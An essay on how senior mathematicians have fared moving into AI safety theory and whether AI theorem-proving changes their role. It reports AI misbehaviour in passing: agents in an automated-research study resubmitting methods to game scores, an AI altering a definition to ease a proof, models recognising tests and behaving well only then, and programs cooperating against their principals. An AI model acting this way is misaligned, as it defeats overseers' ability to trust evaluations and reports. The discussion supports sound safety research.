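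The program could use conditional probability to estimate how much money it gets, given that it takes the $10. But if the program is almost certain that it won't take the $10, this estimate is the ratio of two numbers close to zero and can take almost any value. Making the program occasionally act at random would provide some evidence, but only about the occasions when it acts at random, and other people may respond differently on those occasions.

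One could replace the program's choice with "take the $10" in the description of the world and leave everything else alone. This works for the two notes, but it fails if the program is playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, because it would imagine changing its own move while the copy's stayed the same. The copy's move has to change as well. It is less clear what to do about a differently written program that always gives the same answers, or a person who is merely good at predicting what the program will do.

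In each of these cases, the program and the payoffs are defined exactly, but the word "would" is not. A first step is to propose a rule for what else changes along with the program's choice and test it on the known cases, though a rule that handled all of them might still fail on the next one. There is also no agreed list of properties that a solution must have. Writing that list is partly philosophy, because mathematicians can't examine an impossible world to check whether a definition describes it correctly.

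The relevance to safety is also uncertain. A system that misjudges the actions it rejects can make terrible choices, and one that reasons about copies of itself may cooperate with them in ways its makers didn't expect. But today's AI agents make decisions without any theory of such reasoning, and it isn't obvious that a safe agent would need one.

### Can anyone hand over the parts that matter?

Some people in AI safety want to produce many more problems like MAIS-06. Levine advises newcomers to pick a problem stated in language they already know, reduce it to the simplest interesting case, and start proving things. This might attract people like the student who asked for "cool" topics, who thought safety research would be valuable but had tried and failed to keep working on a problem merely because it was important.

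Simplified problems can also be steps towards better ones. A defender of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, compares it to the Riemann integral, an imperfect definition that later mathematicians replaced with Lebesgue's. It would have made no sense to discard Riemann's definition before understanding its limits.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of MIRI's workshop recruits, is much more pessimistic. MIRI used to tell people that alignment looks like a programming problem but is really a mathematical one. Benson-Tilsen would add that it only looks mathematical, and is really a conceptual problem about what minds are. He doesn't think pointing newcomers at the parts that matter works. Those parts require someone to keep a very large question in mind for years, without shrinking it to something easier, while staying ready to replace even the basic ideas. He says people don't seem inclined to do this, though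 he admits he may be deluded.

Another critic argues that most general questions about programs are intractable because programs are so varied. People who study computation make progress by looking for areas with more structure, and safety researchers would have to do the same while keeping their questions relevant to AI.

Memana's result supports both sides. A well-posed problem attracted someone who solved it within weeks after it was written, as Levine hoped. But the original worry was about how a network will behave on new inputs. This became a question of which method a network learns, then which frequencies it uses, and finally which frequency one neuron uses, where the decisive case was a neuron that had stopped working. Each step made the problem easier to start on but less relevant to the original worry.

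Debate is the best evidence that outsiders can start on neat problems. The 2018 model was unrealistic, but it was exact enough for Barnes to identify the assumption that failed and for other theorists to replace it. Three university researchers could find an error in the 2025 result because it was stated as a theorem. In the forum discussion about cool topics, someone predicted that AI safety would gradually need fewer theory builders and more problem solvers, and this seems to have happened in debate.

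Benson-Tilsen could correctly reply that debate became tractable by leaving the hardest question, what a good answer is, to the human judge. But the part theorists took on still seems to matter, because hidden errors could defeat human oversight whether or not anyone has a theory of minds.

His argument is strongest for impossible suppositions. An outsider can understand the problem in an afternoon and propose a definition the next day, but may have no way of knowing whether it is any good. An experienced researcher can hand over the cases, the failed definitions and the reasons they failed, but judgement about which failures matter is much harder to pass on. The no-coincidence conjecture is an intermediate case because ARC has written down both the informal idea and the formal statement. A newcomer who can't prove the conjecture can still argue that it doesn't capture the idea.

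There is less evidence that working on well-defined problems prepares people for unclear ones. The debate theorists improved an exact model, and Memana answered an exact question. None of them had to define something that had no definition yet, so we can't infer from their success how well they would handle impossible suppositions.

### Writing a better problem

The field is mainly short of good mathematical statements. In Manifund's *formalizing mathematical ai safety research in lean*, a mathematician asks for $7,000 to $30,000 to translate existing safety theory into Lean, writing the definitions and theorem statements by hand and leaving most of the proofs to AI. The applicant concedes that the field currently needs good definitions and conjectures more than proofs.

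- Give a smallest case that a newcomer can try in the first week, such as five numbers and nine neurons, or a vote among 99 papers.
- Rule out the dull answers in advance. MAIS-06 excludes neurons that contribute nothing. The one-neuron problem required the neuron to be active at the start but not to stay active, and the first counterexample used that gap.
- Test every new definition on an example that people already agree about. In a reply to Kumar, Quinn Dougherty proposes a definition of hidden messages in computer programs, but finds it unsatisfying because he has no example of an ordinary message that could get through. The Manifund applicant plans to add small lemmas to each file for the same purpose, having seen an AI system change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove.
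- Say what each possible answer would change. A counterexample to MAIS-06 would be nearly as informative as a proof, whereas a problem that is interesting only if the answer is yes may waste a year of somebody's time.
- State the assumption that connects the mathematics to real systems, and how someone could check it. For debate, this is that real questions have stable arguments and that the judge is usually right about simple ones.
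- List the definitions that have already failed, with the case that defeated each one. This matters most when the problem is still unclear, because a newcomer will otherwise spend the first month reinventing them.
- Name somebody who will read an attempted solution and is willing to change the problem. Critch corrected his theorem when an outsider's software found a gap, and the debate researchers made co-authors of the people who found their mistake.

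## How well did senior outsiders adapt to unclear problems?

A good problem list can get a newcomer started, but Benson-Tilsen's doubt was about what comes later, when someone used to exact statements has to work on a question that doesn't have one. Whether established researchers have adapted depends on the standard used. Solving a problem as somebody else stated it takes skill, but not much adaptation if the statement was already exact. Restating a vague worry in terms of one's own field is harder, and closer to what the recruiters hoped for. Staying for more than a year suggests that the person kept finding worthwhile things to do. If other safety researchers use the work, the restated problem has probably kept some connection with the original worry. A researcher can meet any one of these standards without meeting the others.

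### Tight feedback loops

Eliezer Yudkowsky expected eminent outsiders to disappoint. He made the argument in item 40 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons for thinking that AI will probably kill everyone. He argues that "geniuses" from fields with quick, clear feedback on their results may not do equally great work without it. He adds that they chose fields where others would easily recognise their talent, which weren't necessarily where humanity most needed it. He also thinks the ability that alignment requires is rare, so any particular genius probably lacks it.

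Yudkowsky concluded that paying senior outsiders $5 million each wouldn't produce great alignment work, because they wouldn't know where the real difficulties were or be able to tell good work from bad. Their funders couldn't tell either unless he evaluated everything himself, which he didn't have the stamina to do. He conceded that very talented people who are genuinely interested and have done the reading, especially those still in their twenties, are more likely than a random person to make a core contribution. But he had more hope in promising to pay large rewards for good work once it was done.

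The argument is weaker as a description of mathematics. Specialists can often check a proof fairly quickly, but they judge a definition by what people do with it, which may take decades. A commenter on Xiaoyu He's 2026 post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes a professor's job as partly inventing languages for things nobody could previously discuss. This is a better case for mathematicians than Tsimerman's remark to Be Giant that they are comfortable where the right ideas don't exist yet. Tsimerman has also said he spends almost all his research time solving problems, so his own career is not the best evidence for the remark.

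Yudkowsky doesn't seem to think theorists are incapable of the work. Item 43 describes worlds that survive AI, where half the people going into string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress. String theorists are a natural choice because they get very little feedback from experiments, although he is presumably thinking of people at the start of their careers.

Yudkowsky's prediction is hard to test by his own standard, because he thought almost nobody in AI safety, including insiders, was making real progress. It is easier to check whether other researchers used an outsider's work. He would object to that standard, since he also thought that people in the field choose problems on which they can appear to succeed.

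### Murfet and the geometry of learning

Daniel Murfet is the clearest case of an established mathematician who moved into AI safety. He had spent decades on algebraic geometry, mathematical physics and logic. When Filan (2024) asked him how he came to alignment, in the podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, he said that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and an early paper on how models improve with scale had convinced him that deep learning might have real scientific content. He looked for a way to study it with the mathematics he already knew, and opened a book by Sumio Watanabe, the founder of singular learning theory. The idea that geometry was useful for statistics struck him as crazy, so he put the book away, but he later came back to it.

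Then Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who was interested in alignment, emailed to ask what the theory could contribute. Murfet didn't get round to the first email. When Oldenziel persisted, Murfet answered that he didn't think the theory was useful. The alignment research he could immediately understand was the most mathematical part of the field, by people like Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, but it seemed so far from statistical learning theory that it gave him nothing to work on.

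Murfet changed his mind after reading more about the problem. Nate Soares had predicted informally, without defining either term, that the capabilities of AI systems generalise further than their alignment. Murfet restated this as a question about data. Developers align a model mostly by adding examples of good behaviour to its training data. Some patterns in the data, such as arithmetic, explain many examples, and a model may learn these more deeply than it learns good behaviour. In unfamiliar circumstances, the patterns it learned less deeply may fail first, leaving a capable system that no longer does what its developers wanted. Murfet considers this a fundamental problem in Bayesian statistics, even apart from its relevance to alignment.

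The restatement leaves open what it means for a model to learn one pattern more deeply than another, which is a question a mathematician can work on. Murfet was still at Melbourne when *Announcing Timaeus* introduced the organisation in 2023, with him as research director. He left the university in early 2025 and has now worked on the subject full time for nearly two years.

### What the geometry has found so far

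Timaeus mainly uses estimates of the learning coefficient, which is low when many parameter settings near the trained ones work almost as well. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), by Urdshals, Lau and colleagues including Murfet, related the coefficient to the length of a message.

Suppose someone wants to send a large data set in as few bits as possible by first describing a model of the data and then using the model to compress the data. With *n* data points, describing the model to within an error much smaller than 1/*n* wastes bits, because the data can't distinguish models that close together. If the learning coefficient is λ, the proportion of parameter settings that are good enough shrinks roughly like 1/*n*^λ, so specifying one of them takes about λ log₂ *n* bits. In the classical theory, where the data determine every parameter, λ is half the number of parameters. With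 a million data points, describing a model with 1,000 parameters then takes about 500 × 20 = 10,000 bits. If λ is only 50, it takes about 1,000.

The theorem assumes that some setting of the parameters describes the data perfectly, which is not true of language models. But it suggests that models with a low coefficient should be easier to compress. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a public family of language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters and at many stages of training. One compression method was to store each parameter with fewer bits until the model's error had risen by a fixed amount. Models with higher estimated coefficients generally tolerated less compression, and for much of training the relationship was linear. This is a useful check on the estimates because nobody knows the true coefficient of a large language model.

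A second tool measures how each part of a model is involved in predicting each word. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), also from Timaeus, applies it to a model with three million parameters. In four versions of this model, trained from different random starts, the measurements were enough to distinguish the parts that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Researchers already knew about these parts, so this was more a test of the tool than a discovery.

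A harder test came from outside the group in November 2026. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how the language model Pythia-1B matches brackets. After "( [ ]", for example, the next closing bracket must be ")". They first identified which parts of the model do this by altering parts and observing how its predictions changed. Then they measured how tightly the task constrains the parameters of each of the 144 components at 154 points in training. If these measurements reflect how the model works, a component should become more tightly constrained as it does more of the bracket matching.

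Changes in how steeply the error rises around a component's parameters correlated with changes in the component's importance (median correlation 0.51), but this was largely a trend across the whole model. This steepness is also ordinary curvature, which statisticians could measure without singular learning theory. Ji and colleagues also counted how many directions of movement the task constrains, which is closer to the learning coefficient. The count contained information about individual components and followed changes in importance across the components as a group, but it did not follow the growth of a component that was already part of the bracket-matching mechanism.

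They also found a fault in the usual way of estimating the coefficient, which samples parameter values near the trained ones. At the standard settings, sampling moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the model's immediate surroundings. Keeping the samples close enough to preserve the predictions made the estimate reflect only that restriction. The correlation with compression may still hold, because compression also disturbs all the parameters at once. But it may then reflect the effects of large disturbances rather than the local geometry in Watanabe's theorems.

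Other researchers are using the theory. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, explains the learning coefficient step by step. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) notes that the coefficient's relationship with performance on new data is still only empirical. So Murfet restated a problem, stayed in the field, and produced tools that others think are worth using and testing. None of these results shows the tools catching a danger that other methods missed. A more direct test would be a project on Timaeus's page at MATS to predict how much harmful code in the training data it takes to make a model misbehave more generally.

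### Aaronson looks for a question

The week before he was due to start at OpenAI, Scott Aaronson still didn't know what he would work on. In *OpenAI!*, his blog post of June 2022, he wrote that he had an "absolutely terrible track record" of working on topics merely because he felt he should. He needed a technical question, even a small one, that somebody could potentially answer and on which he had an unusual angle.

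Aaronson had three candidate problems. The first was to develop a theory of dangerous learning, where a single mistake can be fatal, as when someone finds out which mushrooms are poisonous by eating them. The second was to define what counts as an explanation of a neural network's output. The third was to work out how a weak agent can verify the behaviour of a stronger one. A reader who had worked on dangerous learning replied that even approximately optimal behaviour is infeasible to compute in that setting in general, assuming the usual conjectures of complexity theory. In a talk in October 2025, Aaronson returned to explanation and verification but gave no general theory of either. He didn't mention dangerous learning.

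While at OpenAI, Aaronson said in an interview (Filan, 2023) that scientific progress requires a clear mathematical theory or data, because researchers need something outside themselves to show them when they are wrong. Quantum computing had a theory long before it had interesting experiments. Deep learning had plenty of data but hardly any theory, and for decades alignment had neither. He advised researchers in such a field to break off small pieces that have at least one of the two. String theorists, who also lack both, have made progress this way.

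Aaronson's view is close to Yudkowsky's point about feedback loops, but more hopeful. Yudkowsky expected people who depend on feedback to fail at alignment, while Aaronson thought they should choose the parts of alignment that provide it. They disagree about whether work on those parts would help solve alignment. Aaronson compared this work to research on the P versus NP problem, where researchers have solved many smaller problems that any solution would probably require, without learning how much work remains. The comparison is helpful, but P versus NP, unlike alignment, has an exact statement, which makes it easier to tell whether solving a smaller problem is progress.

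Scott Aaronson planned to spend one year at OpenAI and stayed for two. His best-known work there was on watermarking AI-written text, a problem he could define completely with tools from cryptography. OpenAI's safety team had been most excited about debate when it recruited him, but after three years he had no result on debate to report and said he still hoped to do something exciting in that area.

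He got further with a question from Paul Christiano. Random neural networks are closer to what the Alignment Research Center (ARC) cares about, but ARC stated its no-coincidence conjecture for reversible circuits because many random networks give almost the same output for every input, which leaves no coincidence to explain.

ReLU, a common rule for neurons that replaces negative numbers with zero, shows the difficulty. If a very wide network with random weights receives two unrelated inputs, the similarity between their patterns of activity is about 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The similarity rises because ReLU never produces a negative number, so every input pushes the next layer partly in the same direction. After enough layers, the network barely distinguishes the inputs.

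Aaronson and John Dunbar, an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, worked out when this doesn't happen. In networks exponentially wider than they are deep, different inputs lead to unrelated outputs exactly when the function each neuron applies has an average of zero over normally distributed numbers. ReLU meets this condition if the right constant is subtracted from it. As Aaronson acknowledges, the theorem doesn't answer Christiano's question, but it identifies the networks for which the question makes sense. Recruiters had hoped theorists would help with definitions in this way.

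Eric Neyman of ARC also asked Aaronson whether a short digest of a model's training could be as useful as the whole record for understanding the model. Aaronson's possible counterexample comes from cryptography. Let the training record be a very large number *x*, and the trained model be the remainder when 2^*x* is divided by 33. Someone who has *x* can also work out the remainder when 7^*x* is divided by 33. A good digest would be the remainder when *x* is divided by 20, because the remainders of these powers repeat every 20 steps. If *x* is 1,000,003, the digest is 3, so 7^*x* leaves the same remainder as 7³ = 343, which is 13. But finding the number 20 requires knowing that 33 is 3 × 11. If 33 is replaced with a product of two enormous primes, nobody knows how to compute a suitable digest without factoring that product, which is believed to be infeasible on an ordinary computer.

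In 2025 Aaronson still said his main difficulty was finding good problems. He was using a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving to build a group at Texas, which he wanted to be "a sort of theory consulting shop" for alignment researchers, and he asked them to send in their problems. This is a sensible arrangement for someone better at answering questions than finding them, but it leaves safety researchers to find the problems. Aaronson made safety a large part of his work for two years and now describes it as moonlighting from quantum computing.

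### Levine, and those who went back

Lionel Levine, of Cornell University, set out to find problems himself. In October 2024 he gave a talk at the Newton Institute in Cambridge on what mathematicians could contribute to AI safety. His running example was Activated Random Walk, a model from his own research in which particles wander at random, fall asleep and wake one another. He used it to show what language models could and couldn't do in reasoning and coding.

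By September 2026, Levine was writing definitions and problems for other mathematicians. This work suits a field whose problems are unclear, and Memana's solution shows that at least one outsider could use it. It is too early to tell whether established safety researchers will use it too. Levine has kept his professorship, and a talk and an invitation two years apart don't show that safety has been his main research for a year.

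Nik Weaver is the best-documented case of someone who contributed and left. In his reply to MIRI's draft, he restated the problem of trusting a successor in his own terms, without having to change fields. MIRI's later result on logical induction took a different approach. John Baez and the other faculty members at MIRI's early workshops also returned to their own subjects.

Others must have tried and published nothing. In the discussion under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, someone complains that many alignment problems are either ill-defined or too hard, and a working mathematician who occasionally thinks about them agrees. That mathematician may be more typical than Murfet, but has left only a one-line comment.

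### Silence at the whiteboard

Mathematicians can also get lost when someone explains an unclear problem in precise notation. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster, retells a 2026 New York Times article about Mike Winer, who works at ARC. Winer filled a whiteboard with equations for a few visiting mathematicians from the University of California, Berkeley. When he asked whether it made any sense, they looked at him and said nothing.

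Winer decided to explain everything ARC was trying to do, and began again with the danger from AI. ARC wants to estimate the probability of a rare disaster from a model's internals, because ordinary tests might never trigger it. The visitors may have been silent because they couldn't see how the equations related to that aim, or because the talk was hard to follow. One of them, Reese Pathak, then spoke about AI solving problems he had expected to work on for years, and about the future of academic careers.

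The scene is weak evidence about senior outsiders. Pathak was a postdoctoral researcher in statistics, and the others are unnamed. Winer wasn't an established researcher when he joined ARC either. His *Curriculum Vitae* dates his physics doctorate to 2024, and he joined ARC that year. In *AI Chased Me from Academia*, he says he made plenty of mistakes while learning the skills he needed to change fields. Still, within about two years he knew ARC's problem well enough to lecture on it. He also drew on his physics background. The title of his 2025 paper "Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians" refers to the functions physicists use to describe the energy of a system.

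### Own tools or someone else's question?

| Person | Field | Way in | Problem given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Murfet | Algebraic geometry and logic | An email from Gietelink Oldenziel | What can singular learning theory do for alignment? | Answered "nothing", then restated the problem; full time since early 2025; others use and test the tools |
| Scott Aaronson | Complexity theory and quantum computing | A job offer from OpenAI | What can complexity theory do for alignment? | Two years' leave; a watermark and several smaller results; now part-time |
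| Lionel Levine | Probability and combinatorics | His own interest, by 2024 | None | Wrote problems for others; still a professor at Cornell |
| Nik Weaver | Analysis | MIRI's draft paper | How can an agent trust its successor? | A paper within months; stayed in his own field |
| Shafi Goldwasser | Cryptography | Her own research | None known | A paper on hidden backdoors, in which others found technical problems; advises a public funder |
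| Jacob Tsimerman | Number theory | His own alarm about AI | None | Co-founded an institute in September 2026; too early to judge |

Six people are too few for statistics, and they are in the table because they left a record. Someone who spent three months reading about alignment, found nothing to prove and went back to topology would probably not have announced it. There is also no comparison group. Murfet took well over a year to get from his first doubts to a full-time job, and Aaronson had no systematic approach after three years. To judge whether this is slow, we would need to compare them with, say, younger people given the same problems, or senior mathematicians who moved into biology.

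Nearly everybody brings their own tools, so it is more useful to compare exact questions with vague ones. People who brought their own tools may seem to have done better, because Murfet has stayed longest in full-time safety work and Aaronson's most widely used idea relies on standard cryptography. But Weaver also used his own tools on MIRI's question, and Aaronson used his on Neyman's.

Aaronson's record shows how the same person fared on problems that differed in clarity. He could define the watermarking problem himself, and he had a method soon after arriving. He made some progress on Christiano's question, which was almost precisely stated, but reported none on the broad question of what complexity theory could do for debate. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who may not all count as established researchers, did make progress on debate, but they started from someone else's exact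 theorem.

A researcher's own tools are more valuable when the question is vague, because they come with definitions. Murfet could make Soares's prediction measurable only because singular learning theory already had a measure of complexity. But researchers may then choose problems to suit their tools. Murfet told Filan that in 2023 it was reasonable to wonder whether the theory was a "nerd-snipe", a puzzle that absorbs clever people without being useful.

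The histories give some support to both Yudkowsky and Tsimerman. Aaronson looked for problems with quick feedback, as Yudkowsky would have predicted, and found the rest of the field hard to work on. But Murfet, who was well past his twenties, did the reading and restated a problem that MIRI's researchers consider central. Contrary to what Tsimerman says about mathematicians, he wasn't comfortable with it at first, and he had to wait a long time for feedback. Timaeus's programme took shape in 2023, and more than three years passed before Ji and colleagues ran the first test of the geometry against an independently identified mechanism in a pretrained language model.

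## Are mathematicians still needed now that AI proves theorems?

During the three years that Timaeus spent developing its methods, AI models learned to do a large part of an ordinary mathematician's job. *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) describes an experiment that Ronnie Cheng, Shurui Liu and Guoxiong Gao reported on 7 July 2026. Cheng had finished a paper in matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics. The paper was dense and specialised, like most research in pure mathematics. Before releasing it, Cheng gave the same problem to the AI system Danus, which solved it and wrote up an equivalent proof without seeing Cheng's.

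AI soon solved harder problems too. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The company's October release included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems. *AI #189*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, puts the average budget at three hours of computing per problem. In November, as Hindustan Times reported, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

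In 2013 MIRI wanted senior people partly because they would know related results and formal tools. A model can now supply much of that knowledge. A safety group with an exact conjecture can spend an afternoon trying to prove it with a model before asking a professor to give up a sabbatical. Skill at proving well-posed statements still helps people understand a model's answers, but it is no longer scarce, so it is a poor reason to recruit anyone.

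### Research taste

Xiaoyu He, who has been warning colleagues about AI one at a time, disagrees with mathematicians who think AI leaves them nothing to do, arguing that people can choose the right questions and find the best ways to formalise them while AI handles the matrix algebra. AI researchers call this ability research taste, and Xiaoyu He thinks nobody has better taste than mathematicians.

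AI will probably be slower to learn to write good definitions than to prove theorems. Developers can have a model attempt many proofs and reward the ones a checker accepts. No such checker exists for definitions, because their value becomes clear only when mathematicians use them in later work.

But the argument also assumes that mathematicians' taste carries over to safety, which is doubtful. Mathematicians like elegant questions, which aren't always useful. Levine distinguishes "artisanal" mathematicians, who value a theorem for its beauty and the understanding it brings, from "civic" ones, who look for mathematics that would most benefit people outside the profession, though one person can be both. Someone with excellent artisanal taste could still misjudge which theorem would make an AI system safer.

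Weinreich, who opposes all use of AI in mathematics, argues that writing up an argument is an irreplaceable part of understanding it, and that mathematicians need this understanding to take their ideas further. If he is right, today's senior mathematicians developed their taste by proving things themselves for decades, and students who leave the proofs to AI may never develop it.

### Research with a score

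Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI agents do safety research when a score measures their progress. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model (roughly two to seven billion parameters) for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again.

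The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour a method closes. If a model behaves well 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined them with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score. A method that closes 50%, 40% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 32% but a geometric mean of 22%. If a method makes no progress on one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero.

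The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures, and the top method for each also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by chance. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the people $150, so a group that can measure what it wants has a strong reason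 to use the agents.

A second comparison counts more strongly against the argument from taste. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, so on problems with a good score, experienced people's choice of direction made no detectable difference.

People had still chosen the failures and the benchmarks, and their choices mattered because the agents' improvements didn't generalise when they worked on only one benchmark. The jailbreak benchmarks, for example, disguise harmful requests in three different ways, so a model can't do well by learning to spot a single disguise. Choosing failures and benchmarks is the measuring stage of Levine's scheme, and the study doesn't test whether AI could have done it. The study doesn't test mathematicians either, since the 28 participants were already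 safety researchers.

### Research without a score

Most unclear problems don't come with benchmarks, so a researcher has to judge which projects are worth starting. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models make these judgements as experienced people do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for experimental safety projects. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who felt strongly confident had rated one proposal at least two points above the other.

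The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would do so 77% of the time. Someone guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 could barely be distinguished from guessing, and the other models could not be.

The human figure of 77% is less impressive than it looks. It applies to pairs chosen because somebody saw a clear difference. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time when Baig and colleagues included judgements at every level of confidence. The researchers also had only 90 minutes to read 15 proposals before the discussions, or six minutes each. A reader of the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

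Some of the models' mistakes may be easy to fix. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

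Above all, nobody carried out the projects, so the test measures agreement with ten people and can't show who was right. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes a little closer to showing that, by comparing AI agents' research proposals with the papers that human researchers went on to write. Experts who didn't know which were which judged the AI proposals that matched none of those papers to be less feasible, and less likely to succeed, than human papers that were equally unlike the rest. This is evidence against those proposals being good ideas that everyone had missed, though it still rests on judgements of promise rather than on results.

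The two main studies are compatible. AI agents are very good at improving a score, but models are poor at predicting which unscored project an experienced person would choose. No one in either study was asked to propose a mathematical definition, so the evidence for Xiaoyu He's argument is indirect. It suggests that AI has weak taste in safety research, but provides almost no information about whether mathematicians have strong taste in it.

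### AI at work on safety theory

In theoretical research, people and AI already share the work, and AI helps pose questions as well as answer them. Levine wrote his invitation with AI collaborators, and AI drafted and screened the first list of problems in its repository. He still decided that the problems should be about whether AI systems are legible, steerable and cooperative, and that decision required a view of what could go wrong with them.

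AI has also begun to produce safety-related proofs in large numbers. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have formalised in Lean the theory of programs that cooperate by proving things about each other. Given a pair of programs, their software automatically writes the cooperation proof, which a logician once had to write by hand. But Levine points out that programs that can read each other's code might also cooperate against the people they work for. The proof would be equally valid in that case, so someone still has to judge whether the cooperation is desirable.

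Mike Winer's work at ARC fits this division even less well. According to Antena 3, he had spent months testing an idea on simplified networks and had a conjecture he couldn't prove, so he took it to ChatGPT. He first asked for a concise, unambiguous statement of the conjecture, and in 77 seconds the model produced two pages of research-level mathematics. He then told it to prove or refute the conjecture without using tricks to get round the spirit of the problem. It returned several pages of unfinished theory and an assessment that the statement he wanted was plausibly true. He told it to try harder, and it ran for more than two hours. Afterwards he was still asking it to search for counterexamples.

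Here the model made the question precise almost immediately and then struggled with the proof. Winer supplied the idea, and once the question was formally stated, he knew which solutions would be mere tricks. He couldn't have known that from the formal statement alone. An outsider would first have to learn what ARC wants the conjecture for.

ARIA expects a similar division in software. Its programme now builds tools for AI agents that write programs and prove them correct. The agents can write more in an hour than a human team used to write in months, so people can't read it all. ARIA wants its tools to show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can audit the work of a much larger fleet of agents. For the storm-water tank, an agent could find the proof for the backup pump, but people would still have to decide whether a 1% risk of flooding is acceptable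 and whether the model allows for enough rain.

### AI may soon ask good questions too

People's advantage in posing questions may not last. Winer's two pages suggest that turning a clear idea into an exact statement already takes little work. Chen and colleagues also found that they could make agents more original by accepting only methods that another model judged novel. For sycophancy, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. Selecting for novelty didn't reliably produce better methods. In a separate test over several turns of conversation, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

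Fable 5's score on *TASTE* rose from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort reasoning, so its judgement can improve. If developers find a good way to score research questions, they can train models on them much as they did with proofs. In October thezvi called AI systems "good at the type of research taste we can measure". The *TASTE* results are an exception, but developers could also try to raise models' scores on it.

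AI got better at proofs faster than most mathematicians expected, so it would be unwise to plan a career or a ten-year institute on the assumption that AI will stay bad at choosing research questions.

### Vouching for a safety argument

A longer-lasting reason to involve people is that somebody has to decide whether to trust the result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI, 2026) makes this case. It distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree about what a good answer is. The most important fuzzy task is estimating, from all the evidence about a new AI system, how likely it is to be secretly pursuing its own goals.

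This estimate can be badly wrong even if every piece of evidence is correct. Suppose a dangerous system has a one in ten chance of passing each of ten tests. If the tests are independent, it has a one in ten billion chance of passing them all. But suppose each test works only if the system doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and there is a 5% chance that it recognises all ten tests and behaves well throughout. It will then pass all ten at least one time in 20, which is hundreds of millions of times more often than if the tests were independent.

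Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to find in AI research than in human research. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and training on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. People have poor judgement too. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But a company that trusts a mistaken safety assessment may release a dangerous system before anybody discovers the mistake.

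Mathematicians may not be able to do the vouching. Reese Pathak, the statistician who visited Winer, had spent weeks studying OpenAI's new results. He told his hosts that the reasoning in the machine-written proofs seemed alien and that he could no longer follow some of them. Weinreich compares people in this position to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and is certain to win one game or draw both, but only by relaying each grandmaster's moves to the other.

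Once software such as Lean has checked a proof, a person only has to understand the statement and judge whether its assumptions hold for a real AI system. To judge that, a mathematician needs to know how such systems behave. Theorists also haven't solved the problem of combining correlated evidence. Bowkis and colleagues think debate and similar methods may fail because they lack a good way to do this.

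### Whom to recruit, and how soon

This favours people whose definitions others have adopted over people known for proving hard theorems. It also favours people who can read a formal statement and spot the case it leaves out. A safety group could test for this skill by giving candidates a day to find a known gap in an AI-written specification. Some people with modest publication records would do well on a test that some excellent problem solvers would fail.

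The case for recruiting senior researchers also now depends more on their reputations than on their technical knowledge. A young researcher with a good AI model has much of the knowledge that MIRI hoped to get from professors, and nobody has shown that professors are better at choosing safety problems. But a regulator or company board that can't follow a safety argument has more reason to rely on an established researcher, whose reputation would suffer if the argument were wrong.

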